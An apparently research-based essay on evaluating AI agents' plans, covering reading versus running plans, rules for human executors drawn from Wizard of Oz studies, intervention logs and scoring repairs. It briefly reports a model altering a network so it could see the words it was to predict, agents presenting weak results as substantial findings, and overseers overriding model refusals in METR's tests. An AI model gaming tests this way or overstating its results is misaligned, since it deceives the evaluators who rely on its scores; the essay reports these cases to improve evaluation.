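| Signal | Maths | Trivia |
|---|---|---|
| Users' preferences | 52% | 56% |
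| GPT-4o's judgement | 59% | 56% |
| Six reward models (trained to score answers as people would) | 51–60% | 51–53% |
| Trial runs by a GPT-4o agent | 57% | 63% |

These percentages may slightly understate how accurate the signals are. Each plan had only eight or nine runs on average, so luck sometimes decided which plan of a pair counted as more helpful, and even a perfect judge would have disagreed with some of those verdicts. In another result that avoids this problem, users were about as accurate and fast with the plan they had preferred as with the one they had turned down.

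One question was which country invented the sport played by the Auckland Aces, a cricket team. Most users preferred a plan that used a single search, but when one user tried it, the search tool led to an unhelpful page about "Super Smash". The other plan split the task into two smaller searches, and everyone who followed it answered correctly. Nobody could see the first plan's weakness by reading it, because the weakness depended on how the search tool would respond.

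The agent's trial runs were also a poor guide, even though they involved carrying out the plans. As in Liao and Liang's experiments, what worked for one executor did not reliably work for another.

Balepur and colleagues also examined 100 failed runs, by people and by the agent, on the least helpful plans, and found that most failed because of execution errors on valid steps. In one run, a step was to multiply the price of a bracelet by the number of letters in "Jessica", and the user counted six letters instead of seven. A reader who approved that step would have judged the plan correctly but still mispredicted the outcome. Reading might therefore predict success under faithful execution better than these figures suggest, but Planorama did not measure that.

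### Letting a program run or check the plan

When a plan exists only as software, a program can carry it out instead of a person, which can make running it affordable. In *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research*, Si, Yang and colleagues (2026) built a system in which one language model proposes ideas for training other models, a second writes the code, and a computing cluster runs the experiments. The system can test hundreds of ideas, whereas the earlier study tested 43.

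The choice of executor still matters. When Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote the code for its own ideas about training a model in mathematical reasoning, 84% of them produced a valid result. When GPT-5 wrote the code for the same ideas, only 42% did. On a second task, the figures were 90% for Claude and 78% for GPT-5. An evaluator who used only GPT-5 might have blamed the ideas for the failed runs.

Detailed ideas reduce such differences. Bansal and colleagues had two newer models each implement the same 66 ideas, and the two implementations of 58 of them scored nearly the same. Ideas that specified exact settings gave the same result whichever model wrote the code. The larger differences arose when an idea left a choice open, such as which extra data to use, or when one model's implementation failed.

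Running the plan also gives a model the chance to cheat. While developing their system, Si, Yang and colleagues found several times that a model had changed the network so that it could see the words it was supposed to predict. They had to redesign the final test to prevent this. They also tried training a model to propose ideas that did well when run. Its ideas improved on average, but its best ideas did not, because it settled on a few simple ones that were easy to implement. A high success rate can therefore mean either that an agent plans well or that it attempts little, so an evaluator should also check how ambitious the plans were.

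Some failures appear only partway through a long project. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, agents worked on the questions behind two unpublished papers, and the original authors graded the agents' papers and rejected both. The agents had proposed directions much like those the authors had taken, so a reader might well have approved the proposals. But the agents then tested their hypotheses on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets and presented weak negative results as substantial findings.

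Evaluators can also grade a plan on paper and then have it carried out. In *Agent Planning Benchmark* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a language model grades plans for logic, completeness and use of tools. Sun and colleagues also had agents carry out 400 tasks from other benchmarks, and found that revising the plans in line with their criteria improved the results. They suggest that when plans get high grades but often fail in execution, the problem may lie in the execution. Another possible explanation is that the grader overlooked a flaw, as the judges of the household plans did.

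Automatic checks can catch some of the flaws that readers miss, with much less effort than a full run. In *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026), which covers four models and plans of 2 to 30 actions, the most common failure was an action whose preconditions did not hold, such as taking milk from a closed fridge. A checking program can block such actions if somebody has written down the rules. For robots, *PerceptTwin* (2026) provides a simulated copy of the real scene. The simulator reports an error when an action is impossible, and a language model compares the scene before and after the plan to judge whether the change is the intended one. Neither method can detect a problem that the rules or the simulation leave out, such as a glass too slippery to grip.

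### When to read, when to run a sample and when to run everything

Reading the plan is enough when the question is about its text, such as whether it includes a required safety step or resembles published work. It is also enough to reject a plan when the grader can prove a fatal flaw, like the dataset that did not exist, because one impossible step can make a plan fail, whereas approval requires every step to be right. A plan that only looks odd may still work, as Move 37 did. If a plan is too dangerous to run, expert opinion may be the best evidence available, and the evaluator should report the result as an opinion, not a success rate.

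An evaluator who wants an average over many plans, or a comparison of two agents, should run a random sample that includes plans the graders rejected. Suppose that graders approve 600 of an agent's 1,000 plans. The evaluator runs 20 of the approved plans, of which 12 succeed, and 20 of the rejected ones, of which 4 succeed. The estimated success rate is

0.6 × 12/20 + 0.4 × 4/20 = 44%

The graders' approvals alone would have suggested 60%. The estimate from the 40 runs has a margin of error of about 15 percentage points either way, hardly smaller than if the plans had been drawn without any grading, because these grades predict success only weakly. If 19 of the 20 approved plans had succeeded and only 1 of the 20 rejected ones, the margin would have been about 7 points. Good graders reduce the number of runs an evaluator needs, but the evaluator has to run some plans to find out whether the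 graders are good. Comparing agents requires a separate sample for each, since graders may overrate one agent more than another, as they overrated the AI's research ideas more than the experts'.

Graders can help decide which plans to run by marking the ones they feel able to judge. In *SciPredict* (2026), experts predicted the outcomes of experiments in the natural sciences and were right only about 20% of the time. But they were right on 80% of the questions they considered most feasible to predict, and on 5% of those they considered least feasible. An evaluator could run more of the plans that graders find hard to judge and fewer of the rest, as long as the final average weights each group properly. Language models in the same study lacked this ability to tell which outcomes they could predict, so their stated confidence is a less reliable guide.

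Evaluators should run every plan when a program can do it safely and with few resources, when there are only a few plans, or when someone will rely on each plan individually. They should also run every plan when a single success would change the decision, because a sample could miss it. If only one plan in a set of 50 works, a random sample of ten will miss it four times out of five.

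## Setting rules for the person who executes

When a person runs the plans, the evaluator needs rules for what that person may do. Researchers who study how people use computers have dealt with a closely related problem since the 1980s in Wizard of Oz studies, where a hidden person performs functions that participants attribute to a machine.

### The hidden person's job

Kelley (1984), in *An Iterative Design Methodology for User-Friendly Natural Language Information Applications*, used the method to develop a calendar program that took typed English. Participants typed in their appointments without knowing that an experimenter in the next room could intercept every message. At first the experimenter did all the language processing. Kelley then wrote software for it, and in sessions with 15 participants the experimenter stepped in only when the software made a mistake. After each session,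 Kelley added the missing words and phrases, so the program needed less and less help. Finally, six new participants used the program without the experimenter stepping in, and Kelley assessed its performance on those sessions alone.

That last step matters because a human wizard understands far more than the machine would. *Perspectives on Ozlab in the cloud* (Pettersson and Wik, 2014) describes a 1970s study in which managers typed questions into a computer and the experimenter wrote the answers. Few managers realized that a person was answering, and many were extremely impressed by the system's capabilities.

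A wizard also finds it hard to understand less on purpose. *Design by simulation*, part of a 1997 handbook on spoken language systems, considers this one of the hardest parts of the job. It gives the example of a speech recognizer that gets 95% of the words in its vocabulary right. To imitate this recognizer, the wizard would have to misunderstand one known word in twenty at random, which is almost impossible. Software can impose such limits more reliably. In a 1983 experiment that Pettersson and Wik describe, a typist took down dictation, and the computer replaced every word outside a fixed dictionary with XXXX before the speaker saw the text.

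*Simulating speech systems* (Fraser and Gilbert, 1991) reviewed the method for speech technology and discussed its variables and confounding factors. The 1997 handbook sets three conditions for a useful simulation. A person must be able to imitate the future system at a realistic speed. The experimenters need a detailed specification of how that system will behave, often more detailed than they would need to build it. The participants must believe they are dealing with a computer. Because the experiment may be meant to produce the specification, the handbook recommends starting with few constraints on the wizard and adding more in later phases.

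Agent evaluations reverse the wizard's role, because the human executor carries out the machine's decisions instead of making them. The third condition mostly doesn't apply, since usually nobody has to believe in an illusion. The first still applies, because a web page may time out while a person is clicking. The second is the most useful, because it requires the evaluator to specify what the executor stands for, whether a browser tool, a robot or a typical technician. The executor should contribute no more than that would. In the TaskRabbit run, the researcher stood in for a browser tool whose command format ARC had not settled, so nothing determined how forgiving the researcher should be with the model's commands.

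Experimenters can also simulate the person. *The Oz of Wizard* (Steinfeld, Jenkins and Scassellati, 2009) discusses studies that evaluate a robot's behaviour with a simulated human, and distinguishes rigorous models of people from simplified placeholders. The distinction applies to the simulated phone customers in τ²-Bench. Results with these customers carry over to real ones only as far as the two behave alike.

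### What robot researchers controlled

Riek (2012), in *Wizard of Oz studies in HRI*, reviewed 54 experiments on human-robot interaction published between 2001 and 2011. In 90.7% of them, the researchers constrained what the wizard could produce, for example by providing a fixed set of sentences for the robot to speak. Only 11% constrained what the wizard could recognize. Two experiments (3.7%) reported measuring the wizard's errors, and 5.4% reported training the wizard beforehand. Some of the other researchers may have done these things without reporting them.

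Neglecting recognition matters most for silent repair, which happens between reading a step and acting on it. Suppose a technician may perform only the actions on a list, which includes setting the incubator's temperature. Human cells grow at 37 °C, but the agent swaps the digits and writes 73 °C. The technician assumes this is a slip and sets 37 °C. Setting the temperature is a permitted action, so a rule about actions does not prevent the repair. Preventing it requires a rule about reading, such as "carry out every stated value as stated".

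Results also depend on what the wizard can perceive. In *Users and Wizards in Conversations* (Miniota, Torubarova and Pereira, 2026), five wizards held 75 conversations with 25 users through a robot head. With the most restricted interface, the wizard saw video, read an automatic transcript of the user's speech and chose among prepared sentences. A second interface added live sound. A third used a virtual-reality headset to pass the wizard's own speech and facial expressions to the robot. Silences were longest with the first interface, which differed from the second only in lacking live sound. Users preferred the robot when the wizard could speak freely through the headset.

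Miniota and colleagues therefore want more studies with the headset, which they think better reflects future robots. That makes sense for exploring what people would like from them, but in a test of an existing agent, the same freedom would add the person's abilities to the agent's score.

Riek proposed a list of questions that researchers should answer whenever they publish a Wizard of Oz study with a robot. The seven questions about the wizard also apply, with little change, to a person who executes an AI's plan.

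| What Riek asks about the wizard | Counterpart for a human executor |
|---|---|
| How many wizards took part? | How many executors, and how many runs did each carry out? |
| Who were they, for example the researchers or people new to the study? | What training and experience did they have, and did they work for the agent's developer? |
| Did they know the hypothesis about the users' behaviour? | Did they know the goal, the expected result or which agent wrote the plan? |
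| What could they produce, and what controlled it? | Which actions could they take, and what could they report back to the agent? |
| What could they recognize, and what controlled it? | How were they to read vague, mistaken or badly worded steps? |
| How did the experimenter control for deliberate and accidental errors? | How often did they botch a sound step or repair a flawed one? |
| How much training did they receive, and of what kind? | What did they practise, and how well did they follow the rules by the end? |

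The list also covers which of the robot's functions were autonomous, what instructions the users received, whether the simulation convinced them, what the researchers kept constant in the surroundings, and whether the paper discusses the method's limitations. For an agent, answering the autonomy question means listing which parts of the job software did and which parts a person did.

Filling in the list does not guarantee a useful answer. *Eye-tracking-Driven Shared Control for Robotic Arms* (2025) presents its experiments in Riek's format, with an experimenter acting as the wizard. Under wizard error for the physical robot tests, the paper reports that the researchers repeated an experiment when the robot malfunctioned, which happened once. This describes a fault in the robot, so readers still don't know how often the wizard made mistakes.

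Later work has mostly dealt with reporting in general. For *A Systematic Review on Reproducibility in Child-Robot Interaction*, Spitale, Stower and colleagues (2023) examined 325 studies and found gaps in how they reported participants, study design and implementation. In *Towards Improved Replicability of Human Studies in Human-Robot Interaction*, Bagchi, Holthaus and colleagues (2023) drafted a standard form on which researchers state whether the robot was autonomous, controlled by a wizard or a mixture of the two, and how many trials they excluded and why. Nine experts reviewed a reporting form in *Would Human-Robot Interaction Conferences Benefit From More Formal Reporting?* (2025) and saw substantial value in it. But in *Unpacking Lived Experiences of Wizards of Oz*, a proposal for a workshop that aims to write guidelines for wizards, Thunberg, Samuelsson-Gamboa and colleagues (2026)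 say that the wizard's effect on results remains under-explored.

A language model can also be the wizard. In *On LLM Wizards*, Fang, Bravo and colleagues (2024) gave the role to GPT-4, first in 131 conversations with participants also simulated by GPT-4, and then with people. The simulated conversations usually began well, but some later went off track, and successive messages became increasingly similar. GPT-4 dates from 2023, so its failures are weak evidence about current models. Running simulations first is still worth copying, because a cheap simulation can expose bad rules before anyone recruits a technician. However, a language model that executes a plan may also guess what a vague step means, so it needs the same limits on recognition as a person.

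### Writing the rules

The right executor depends on what the evaluator wants to measure. A hospital laboratory considering an agent for its own staff should test it with those staff. If the plan must be followed exactly as written, experts are too inclined to fix its flaws, and novices are too likely to botch sound steps. A reasonable compromise is someone with good manual skills who has never done the procedure but practises each basic operation beforehand.

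The next measure is a command grammar, a fixed set of forms in which the agent has to write its steps. For a browser, it might contain "click [element]" and "type [text] into [field]". For a cell laboratory, it might contain "add [volume] of [liquid] to [vessel]" and "warm [item] to [temperature]". The agent receives the grammar with its task. Before the executor sees a step, a program can check it and return it to the agent if a value is missing. This works like the dictation experiment's dictionary, and it is more reliable than asking a person to act as if they did not understand something. The program would still accept 73 °C, because the form is correct, so the executor also needs the rule about stated values. Pettersson and Wik report on a 1993 study in which a wizard played a software assistant. The experimenters similarly found that the assistant's behaviour had to follow a formal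 model, so that it would be consistent and others could repeat the experiment.

The rules must also specify how the executor handles ambiguous steps. Suppose the agent writes "Warm the medium and add it to the cells", where the medium is the liquid that feeds them, but gives no temperature. The table shows how an executor would handle this step at three levels of latitude, and what the executor would do if the agent had given a wrong temperature.

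| Latitude | The vague step | "Warm the medium to 73 °C" | What the success rate describes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Does nothing and returns a fixed message: "Temperature and volume missing" | Warms it to 73 °C | A robot or program that needs exact commands |
| Medium | Uses defaults that the evaluator wrote down before the first run, such as 37 °C and 2 ml per dish | Warms it to 73 °C, because defaults fill gaps but never replace a stated value | Staff who follow a laboratory's standard procedures |
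| High | Chooses the temperature, volume and speed by their own judgement | Warms it to 37 °C and notes the change | An experienced laboratory using the agent as an adviser |

An executor with low latitude still makes some choices, such as how fast to pour. At every level of latitude, the executor should stop if a step is dangerous.

If a step is impossible, the executor should report only what the tool or worker they stand in for would report. They can say that the bottle is empty, but adding that there's another in the cold room is a hint, unless the agent asked where to find more or the evaluation is meant to include a helpful colleague. Fixed wordings for the most common problems keep executors from cueing the agent by accident.

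Executors who know a plan's goal tend to repair the plan to reach it. When the aim is faithful execution, they should therefore see one step at a time and not know the expected result or which agent wrote the plan. This won't always hide the goal, since anyone who warms medium and adds it to cells can guess that the cells are meant to survive. It also creates a safety problem, because someone who sees only single steps may not notice that two of them are dangerous together. A second person can read the whole plan beforehand, with the power to stop a run but not to give advice. When executors have high latitude, they should know the goal if staff in the real workplace would know it.

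Training should include practice plans with deliberate gaps and mistakes, because a clean plan gives the executor no chance to break the rules. In a pilot, executors will meet cases the rules don't cover. The evaluator can write a rule for each, repeat the pilot until few new cases appear, and then freeze the rules. Pettersson and Wik describe a similar approach, in which Mavrikis and Gutierrez-Santos, two developers of teaching software, ran successive rounds that reduced both the channels through which a human teacher could communicate with the student and the teacher's freedom to improvise.

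To measure executor errors during the evaluation, the evaluator can mix a few plans with known flaws into the agent's plans and count how many the executor silently corrects. Adding sound plans with known outcomes would reveal execution errors. These checks need fairly many planted plans. If an executor corrects none of 20 planted flaws, the true rate of silent repair could still be as high as about 14%, at 95% confidence. Each executor also needs a separate check. In experiments from 2012 that Pettersson and Wik summarize, the consistency of a simulated system depended partly on how the wizard (the person simulating it) interpreted participants' actions and on whether the wizard changed.

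*Design by simulation* recommends setting a tolerable margin for cases in which the wizard understood something they should not have, and discarding any conversation that exceeds it. Discarding runs this way would bias an agent evaluation. Suppose that 40 of an agent's 100 plans are sound, and that the executor's only mistake is to silently repair 12 of the 60 flawed ones. The as-run success rate is 52%. Discarding the 12 repaired runs gives 40 out of 88, or 45%, which is still too high because every discarded plan was flawed. Rerunning those 12 plans with an executor who follows the rules would give the correct 40%.

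### METR's rules of 2023

Kinniment, Sato and colleagues at METR offer a good model for rules about intervening in *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (2023). They tested four agents on 12 tasks, such as finding a password in a file system or setting up a Bitcoin wallet, in 48 runs. A program carried out the agents' commands, so no human was an executor in the full sense, but a human overseer watched each run and had the same opportunities to help as an executor would.

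Every task came with four sets of written instructions: the agent's task, how a person should prepare the agent's environment, when the overseer should interrupt and simulate a response, and what counted as complete or partial success. Overseers did not normally assist the agents. According to the report, they usually intervened to simulate the result of an action that would have affected the outside world, to override a refusal without adding information about the task, or to correct a fault in METR's own tools. In one run, the browsing tool offered the agent a page element outside the visible window, and the overseer scrolled the page so that the agent's typing would work, but the agent still failed the task.

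One intervention in the 48 runs fit none of these categories. An overseer ended a browsing session that had run into a CAPTCHA. The agent then tried other approaches and failed. Because the report discloses this, readers can see that the intervention did not produce a success.

The categories depend on where a problem comes from, so being stuck does not by itself qualify an agent for help. They would have ruled out the hint in the TaskRabbit run, because the mistake was in the model's own reasoning. METR also defined when a run ended: the agent succeeded, returned an answer or otherwise considered the task finished, gave up, or kept repeating nearly the same commands without any significant change in the situation. Such a rule stops an overseer from giving more time to runs that look promising.

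The simulated responses are the weakest part of the scheme. In one task, overseers received the agent's emails in place of the real recipient and decided how to reply. Instructions can limit these replies but cannot cover every message, so an overseer could make the task easier or harder without breaking a rule. Evaluators who need simulated people could write likely replies in advance or have someone who has not followed the run write the replies.

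### When strict rules fail an agent over syntax

Under strict rules, a capable agent can fail over a missing bracket or an unusual verb. This is a serious objection, since some of the household plans failed only because the simulator could not parse ordinary phrases. An evaluator interested in planning learns little from such failures, and a company could easily fix them with better software.

A lenient executor is still a poor remedy, because nobody can tell afterwards how lenient the executor was. Improving the agent's instructions before the scored runs is better. While developing their agents, Kinniment and colleagues noticed that GPT-4 tried to use a file-summarizing command on a web address, so they added a sentence to the instructions saying that the command did not work on web addresses. Such a change applies to every later run, and anyone can read it. However, evaluators should use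 practice tasks to develop these changes. Kinniment and colleagues acknowledge that they developed their software partly on tasks that overlapped with the test, which may have raised the scores, and they recommend keeping the two sets separate.

Evaluators can also return a clear error message and let the agent try again. The agents in METR's tests recovered from some mistakes this way, especially when the message was informative. If an agent keeps making the same formatting error after a clear message, the error is no longer trivial, because an agent working alone would be just as stuck.

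A third remedy is to make the grammar more tolerant. Kelley's calendar program stored three appointments incorrectly because one participant typed times like "630" instead of "6:30". Kelley blamed the program because a human would have understood. By the same reasoning, an evaluator could accept both forms from an agent, as long as the rule exists before the first run and applies to every agent in the comparison. Kelley also reported results under two definitions of error. The program handled 97% of the 87 appointments correctly if only wrongly stored appointments counted as errors, but 86% if errors also included mistakes that users caught, attempts that the program abandoned and cases in which it had to ask for clarification. Similarly, an evaluator can report success under both a strict and a tolerant grammar. A large gap between the two results suggests that the interface needs work before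 anyone draws conclusions about the agent's planning.

Tolerance should cover only slips that every competent reader would resolve the same way, such as "630" for "6:30" in a calendar. It should not cover "Add 1.000 ml", which means one millilitre in some countries and a thousand in others. A technician who sees the size of the dish will know which amount the agent must have meant, but under strict rules should still send the step back.

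## Recording repairs and counting them in the score

Even executors who follow strict rules will make some repairs, so an evaluator needs a record of them. Asking executors to write down every change is not enough, because people can report only the changes they notice. A technician who reads "spin the tubes for five minutes" will first balance the centrifuge by placing tubes of equal weight opposite each other. The plan may not mention this step, and skipping it could wreck the machine, but the technician sees it as part of spinning tubes and may not think to report it. Experienced people fill in more of a plan by habit than beginners do, so the executors who help an agent most may report the smallest share of their help.

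### How a helpful person steers an agent

Clever Hans was a horse whose trainer unknowingly cued it. When the psychologist Oskar Pfungst had people ask the horse questions whose answers they didn't know, it usually failed.

In *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, Kambhampati (2024) sees the same effect when a person repeatedly prompts a language model to improve its plan. The model guesses, and the person, who knows which solutions are right, steers it towards one, perhaps unintentionally.

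A person can guide a model to a correct plan while saying very little. Suppose a plan has five steps with four options for each, and the model guesses blindly. Its first plan has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being right. A user who knows the solution then repeatedly points to the first wrong step and asks the model to reconsider. If the model never repeats a rejected option, it reaches a perfect plan after at most 15 corrections. The user has found every mistake and decided when to stop, without supplying any of the steps.

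Kambhampati gives the person all the credit and blame for the accuracy of such plans, which goes too far if the model does better than guessing. A model that gets four steps right needs much less correcting than one that gets none, but the difference is visible only if someone has counted the corrections.

Kambhampati suggests asking whether a person or a program gives the feedback, who certifies the final answer, and whether the feedback adds knowledge about the problem or merely prompts the model to try again. He recommends feedback from a sound external checker, a program that checks plans against the rules of the task and never approves one that breaks them.

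Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023), in *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, tried this with GPT-4, mainly on Blocksworld, a standard puzzle about stacking coloured blocks in a given order. GPT-4 alone solved 34% of the problems. The researchers then took 50 problems it had failed and gave it feedback from a checking program, which identified the faulty step and the condition it violated, for up to 15 rounds. GPT-4 solved 41 of the 50, after 3.7 rounds on average. If those 50 were typical of its failures, GPT-4 with the checker would have solved about 88% of all the problems.

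The program giving this feedback locates mistakes, as a helpful user might, but it applies the same rules to every plan and can stay attached to the agent when no person is around. The 88% is therefore a fair score for GPT-4 combined with a checker, though not for GPT-4 alone. The feedback alone does not explain the score. When Valmeekam and colleagues disguised the same puzzle by renaming its actions and conditions, GPT-4 received the same kind of feedback but solved only 5 of 50 failed problems.

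Kambhampati's warning about human feedback applies to strong models as much as to weak ones. He also concluded that language models do not really reason or plan, but the mathematical results of 2026 have made that view outdated.

Two user studies from the same project, now mainly of historical interest, show how much a person's success rate can differ from the model's. In the earlier version of *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), 22 people worked on a Blocksworld problem with a plan suggested by a predecessor of GPT-4, and 23 worked on one without help. The model's plans were correct for only 7% of the problems, yet 82% of the people who saw its suggestions produced a correct plan, compared with 74% of those who did not. Treating 82% as the model's planning ability would overestimate it about twelvefold.

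Valmeekam and colleagues repeated the study using suggestions from GPT-4, with 48 assisted participants and 49 unassisted ones. They found no significant difference between the groups in accuracy, time or mental effort. Three of the assisted participants accepted a wrong suggestion as correct, and two of them submitted it. Most people evidently relied on their own planning, which was easy for them in this puzzle. People carrying out a plan in an unfamiliar field would be less able to do that.

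### When people may change the plan

People who are free to change a plan can repair it or spoil it. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) measured both effects with 248 participants and an assistant built on GPT-3.5, a model from 2022. The assistant wrote a plan for each of six everyday tasks and then carried it out in a simulation, one action per step. The researchers knew beforehand that three of the plans were flawed and three were sound.

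They randomly assigned participants to four conditions. Some could only watch. Others could edit the plan before execution, correct or replace the assistant's actions during execution, or do both. The table gives the share of runs with the right result.

| Task | Starting plan | Only watched | Could edit the plan | Could step into execution | Could do both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Flawed | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
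| Pay a credit card | Flawed | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair | Flawed | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Book flights | Sound | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan a trip | Sound | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Editing the plan significantly helped with the currency task and significantly harmed the alarm task. The currency plan had combined two transactions into one step, so the assistant always missed one of them. Participants could fix this by splitting the step, but few did. The alarm plan needed no changes, and participants who edited it sometimes broke it.

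Intervening during execution helped significantly only with the trip. The plan was sound, but the assistant often picked an itinerary that contradicted the request, and an attentive participant could reject it. The other differences may be due to chance. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one, and of the 124 who could intervene during execution, 114 changed at least one action. Yet the four conditions hardly differed on average, so an evaluator who looked only at the overall success rate might have concluded that people made no difference.

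Participants overlooked many flaws partly because the plans looked good. Of those who could not edit, 79% to 97% said they trusted a flawed plan to produce the right outcome, depending on the task and condition. One participant wrote, "I mostly left the default plans (they looked fine)". Most people in the study were therefore poor at repairing plans, but they were online workers looking at unfamiliar ones. A technician reading a protocol in their own field would probably catch more flaws.

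### Keeping an intervention log

An intervention log lists every difference between what the agent proposed and what the executor did. To make one, the evaluator first saves a timestamped copy of the plan before the executor sees it, or of each step as it arrives if the agent gives one step at a time. Without these copies, nobody can later tell the agent's original wording from a version that someone tidied up.

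The evaluator then records the execution without relying on the executor's memory. On a computer, software can store every click and command. In a laboratory, a camera over the bench and the instruments' records can capture most actions and settings, including the temperature an incubator was actually set to. The evaluator also needs every word the executor sent to the agent, since a seemingly neutral description of the result may contain a hint.

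Afterwards, somebody other than the executor compares the plan with the recording and classifies each difference.

| Kind of difference | Example | Treatment in the score |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted gap-filling | The plan gives no volume, and the executor uses the default in the rules | Counts as unaided |
| Repair | The plan says 73 °C, and the executor sets 37 °C | A success counts as as-run but not as unaided |
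| Hint | The executor asks the agent whether 73 °C isn't rather hot | Same as a repair, and the log marks all later steps as following a hint |
| Execution error | The executor adds 20 ml instead of 2 ml | A failure may not be the plan's fault |
| Harmful change | The executor "corrects" a value that was right | Same as an execution error |
| Neutral change | The executor labels the dishes in a different order | None |

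Neutral changes should have their own category because they can be common. In the television repair task, He and colleagues checked whether the assistant's actions exactly matched a reference sequence and, separately, whether the result was right. When people could step into the execution but not edit the plan, 12% of runs matched exactly, but 42% had the right result. Logging every difference as a repair or a mistake would have misclassified many of those runs.

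Classifying differences takes judgement, so a second person should independently classify a random sample. For *Evaluating Language Models for Mathematics through Interactions* (2023), four researchers sorted people's messages to AI assistants into ten categories and an "other" category. Only one annotator classified each message, though the team discussed unclear cases. This is a sensible way to explore new data, but readers can't tell how often two annotators would have agreed.

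Simple agreement can be misleading when most differences fall into one category. Suppose that two coders each label 25 of 100 differences as repairs. They agree on 17 repairs and on 67 differences that are not repairs, which makes 84% agreement. But two people assigning the same number of labels at random would agree on 62.5% of cases (0.25² + 0.75²). Cohen's kappa is a common statistic that corrects for this:

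κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.84 − 0.625) ÷ 0.375 ≈ 0.57

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. At 0.57, the evaluator should make the definitions more precise and code the differences again. The coders should not know whether a run succeeded, because a change looks more like a repair if they know the cells survived.

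### From the log to a range of scores

Suppose a laboratory runs 50 of an agent's plans and 34 succeed, 14 of them after a repair. Of the 16 failures, 3 are execution errors. As-run success is 34/50, or 68%. Unaided success is (34 − 14)/50, or 40%.

The evaluator may also want to know how many of the plans would have succeeded under faithful execution. The runs don't show this directly, because nobody ran the 14 repaired plans without the repair or the 3 botched plans with a more careful technician. But the evaluator can use the log to narrow the range of possible answers.

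| Outcome of the run | Runs | Fewest that would succeed under faithful execution | Most that would succeed under faithful execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success without a repair | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Success after a repair | 14 | 0 | 14 |
| Failure through an execution error | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Failure without an execution error | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 50 | 20 (40%) | 37 (74%) |

The lower bound assumes that every repair saved a plan from failing, and that the botched plans would have failed even if carried out correctly. For example, a technician may drop a dish in step 3 of a plan whose step 8 would have killed the cells. The upper bound assumes that none of the repaired flaws was fatal and that all the botched plans were sound. A plan that says 38 °C instead of 37 °C has a flaw, but the cells might survive it. An agent that gives one step at a time might also have noticed and corrected the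 problem without help.

As-run success lies between the two bounds, so we cannot tell from these 50 runs whether the executors raised or lowered the agent's score. The executors may have raised it by as much as 28 percentage points or lowered it by as much as 6. Unlike the model with s, r and f, the bounds require no assumption about how often executors repair or botch plans. They leave out sampling error, which with only 50 runs widens the range to about 28% to 84%.

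Expert judgement is the easiest way to narrow the bounds. Specialists who do not know how the runs ended can decide which of the 14 repaired flaws would certainly have been fatal. For example, they need no experiment to judge that a plan to warm human cells to 73 °C would fail. If 9 of the 14 flaws are clearly fatal, at most 8 (5 + 3) of the uncertain plans could have succeeded, and the upper bound falls from 74% to 56%.

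The evaluator can then rerun the remaining eight plans exactly as written. If four succeed, the estimate is 24/50, or 48%. A single rerun can succeed or fail by luck, so plans with variable outcomes need several reruns.

Reruns are less informative when the agent responds to each result, because it may propose different steps the second time. In software, the evaluator can copy the environment's state just before the repair and continue from there both with and without the repair, much as Liao and Liang did with swapped actions. A laboratory can sometimes do the same by preparing two dishes, one for the step as written and one for the repaired version. It has to send the agent only the results from the dish that follows the plan, because results from the other dish would give the agent hints.

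The lower bound also depends on a complete log, since an unrecorded repair makes an aided success look unaided. To test the log, an evaluator can mix in harmless plans that cannot succeed without repair. Suppose 15 of 20 such plans succeed. Somebody must have repaired all 15, so if the log lists only 12 of these repairs, it records about 80% of them. At that rate, the 14 repairs logged among the agent's own successes suggest a true number of 14/0.8, or about 17 or 18. Three or four of the 20 apparently unaided successes were probably repaired too, which puts unaided success closer to 33% than 40%.

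This correction is rough, because 12 out of 15 is compatible with a log that contains anywhere from about half of all repairs to nearly all of them. It also assumes the planted flaws are about as noticeable as the agent's own. An evaluator who plants only absurd temperatures will learn little about how often the log omits a subtle change to the order of two steps, so the planted flaws should resemble mistakes the agent made in practice runs.

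### Repair as a cost

Counting a repaired run as either a success or a failure leaves out how much work the repair took. Studies of AI-written code provide some of the best evidence on repair effort, because programmers can estimate how long a flawed program would take to fix.

METR's *Research Update* of August 2025 tested an agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 tasks from two large open-source software projects. The tasks had taken people an average of 1.3 hours each. The agent's code passed the projects' automated tests 38% of the time. But METR reviewed 15 of the agent's submissions by hand and judged that none could go into the project without further work. Even code that behaved correctly often lacked adequate tests or documentation, or broke the project's formatting rules.

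METR estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make a submission usable, or 26 minutes if it had already passed the tests. The 26 minutes is about a third of the time people had spent doing the tasks from scratch. These are rough estimates by reviewers who had not written the original code, and only four of the reviewed submissions had passed the tests. The agent may not have saved people the other two thirds, since somebody must first read the code and find its faults.

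In a later, larger study, METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four open-source maintainers reviewed 296 AI-written code changes without knowing who or what had written them. The changes came from five models released between mid-2024 and September 2025 and addressed problems from SWE-bench Verified, a widely used coding benchmark. The maintainers would have rejected about half of the changes that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for the reviewers' inconsistency.

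That adjustment is similar to planting known items in an agent evaluation. METR mixed in 47 changes that people had written and the projects had accepted. The maintainers approved only 68% of these, so METR divided the AI's approval rates by 0.68. If reviewers approved 34% of a model's changes, its adjusted score would be 50%. Without the human-written changes, METR would have blamed the models for rejections caused by strict or inconsistent reviewing.

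Automated tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* points out that programmers often write tests to confirm one particular solution, so the tests may reject other valid ones. METR found little of this in its sample. Maintainers reviewed code that had failed the tests for 27 problems, and the tests had rejected a valid solution to only one.

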